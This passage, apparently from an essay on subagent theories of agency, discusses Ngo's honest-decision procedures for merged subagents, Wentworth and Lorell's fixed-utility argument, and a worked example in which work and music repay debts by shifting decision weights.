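In 2025 Ngo developed his idea into an alternative to the single utility function. He begins with two people, Alice and Bob, who each care only about how much cake they get and value every slice equally. If they merged into one agent that maximised a weighted sum of their utilities, it would give all the cake to whichever had the larger weight. With equal weights, it would be indifferent about who got what, and a tiny incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin for control, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement. The merged agent would also have to ask them for their utilities, and either could lie.

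Critics replied that equal weights look better when the difficulty of serving each person varies. If the merged agent gives each slice to whoever is easier to serve at the time, both can expect more cake than they would get alone. The same applies to the evening hour if it always goes to whoever values it more. Ngo answered that Alice must trust Bob, or the merged agent, to keep counting her interests once she has given up her power. He thinks parties will often keep some power and accept some inefficiency.

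Ngo proposes that subagents agree on procedures in which each does best by being honest. They would predict events through an internal betting market. To choose actions, they would bid for the right to carry out a plan, and the winner would receive the reward the plan produced. To settle values, each would vote, and the mind would adopt one vote chosen at random. He conjectures that subagents bargaining over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this combination, but he hasn't proved it.

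The auction again needs a currency, a reward that every subagent values and can save. The random vote doesn't need one, but it doesn't account for urgency. If work and music vote on who gets tonight's hour, each will vote for itself, and the result is a coin toss. They could do better by trading votes across evenings, much as they could with rationed claims, if they could enforce the trade. Ngo expects subagents to compromise by bargaining over their votes, but notes that this also rewards a subagent for starting from an extreme position.

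### How an efficient mind would look from outside

Suppose first that a credit is worth the same to work and music, and that they use the hour efficiently every evening. Past payments then affect who holds the credits but not how the hour is used. To an observer who could see how much each values the hour, the mind would seem to have a single, fixed utility function, as Wentworth and Lorell predict.

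In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth gave financial markets as an example of the opposite. A market's choices depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders, so two markets facing the same prices can behave differently because of their histories. Assuming that a credit is always worth the same to everyone removes this effect, but that assumption doesn't apply to a mind without such credits, because its subagents have to repay each other with future control.

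In this example, a mind gives music the hour when w × v is larger than c, where w is music's current weight and starts at 1. Values are redrawn from a uniform distribution every evening, and work and music have agreed to treat their scales as equal. They record debts with Athey and Segal's balanced payment, so music owes (v² − c²)/2 after each evening, but they settle these debts by adjusting w. The example illustrates how the economics might apply to a mind and isn't a published result.

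On Monday the hour is worth 0.60 to music and 0.57 to work, so music gets it. On Tuesday the values are 1 and 0.20. Music gets the hour again and owes 0.48. The two agree to multiply music's values by w = 0.9 until music has repaid this. On Wednesday the values are 0.60 and 0.57, as on Monday, but 0.9 × 0.60 is only 0.54, so work gets the hour.

An observer unaware of the debt would see the mind choose music on Monday and work on Wednesday in identical circumstances. With w at 0.9, the decision differs from the efficient one on 5% of evenings. The two values are close on those evenings, so the mind loses only 1% of what efficient decisions would gain over a coin toss. Music gives up about 0.033 per evening, so it repays the debt in about 14 evenings, and work receives 0.46 of the 0.48.

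Repaying more slowly reduces even this loss. If music repaid over 144 evenings with w at 0.99, the total loss would fall from 0.024 to 0.0024, because the loss per evening depends on the square of the change in weight. But new debts keep arising, so the weight would keep moving. Without repayments, the balance would typically reach about 2.1 in either direction after 100 evenings. Large balances would need either a limit or a bigger shift in control.

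Weights can also drift because subagents disagree about facts. Wentworth and Lorell note that different beliefs might prevent their contract but would also allow bets and insurance. In his research on negotiable reinforcement learning, Andrew Critch shows that when parties with different beliefs agree on a Pareto-efficient plan, control should shift towards whoever predicts events better. Suppose music thinks there is an 80% chance that an orchestra will invite the person to play this month, while work thinks the chance is 40%. If they start with equal weights, music's weight should be twice work's after an invitation and a third of work's if none comes. Each accepts this because it expects to gain by its own forecast. This shift, unlike the one that repays a debt, happens even when neither subagent has private information.

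Neither kind of drift makes the mind irrational by the standard in *Why Subagents?*, because Wentworth includes history in the description of a situation. A person might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Both choices are consistent if being in New York counts as a different situation depending on where the person came from. For work and music, the relevant history is the outstanding debt.

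This suggests a way to reconcile the drift with Wentworth and Lorell's argument. When the subagents first agree, the best available plan maximises a fixed weighted sum of their expected payoffs. But private information and the lack of credits restrict which plans they can choose. A plan that ignored past claims would give each subagent a reason to exaggerate, so the best available plan has to respond to those claims. Its choices on a given evening therefore need not maximise the original sum.

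Evidence about real minds could in principle distinguish repeated bargaining from other explanations of inconsistent behaviour. If subagents compensate each other with control over later decisions, a goal that won recently should be more likely to lose the next close decision. Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo predict the reverse for brain systems with a model in which a system that needed more in the past gets more now. Habit would also favour the recent winner. A researcher testing these predictions would need occasions on which the two needs were about equally strong, which is hard to establish when only the subagents know how strong their needs are.
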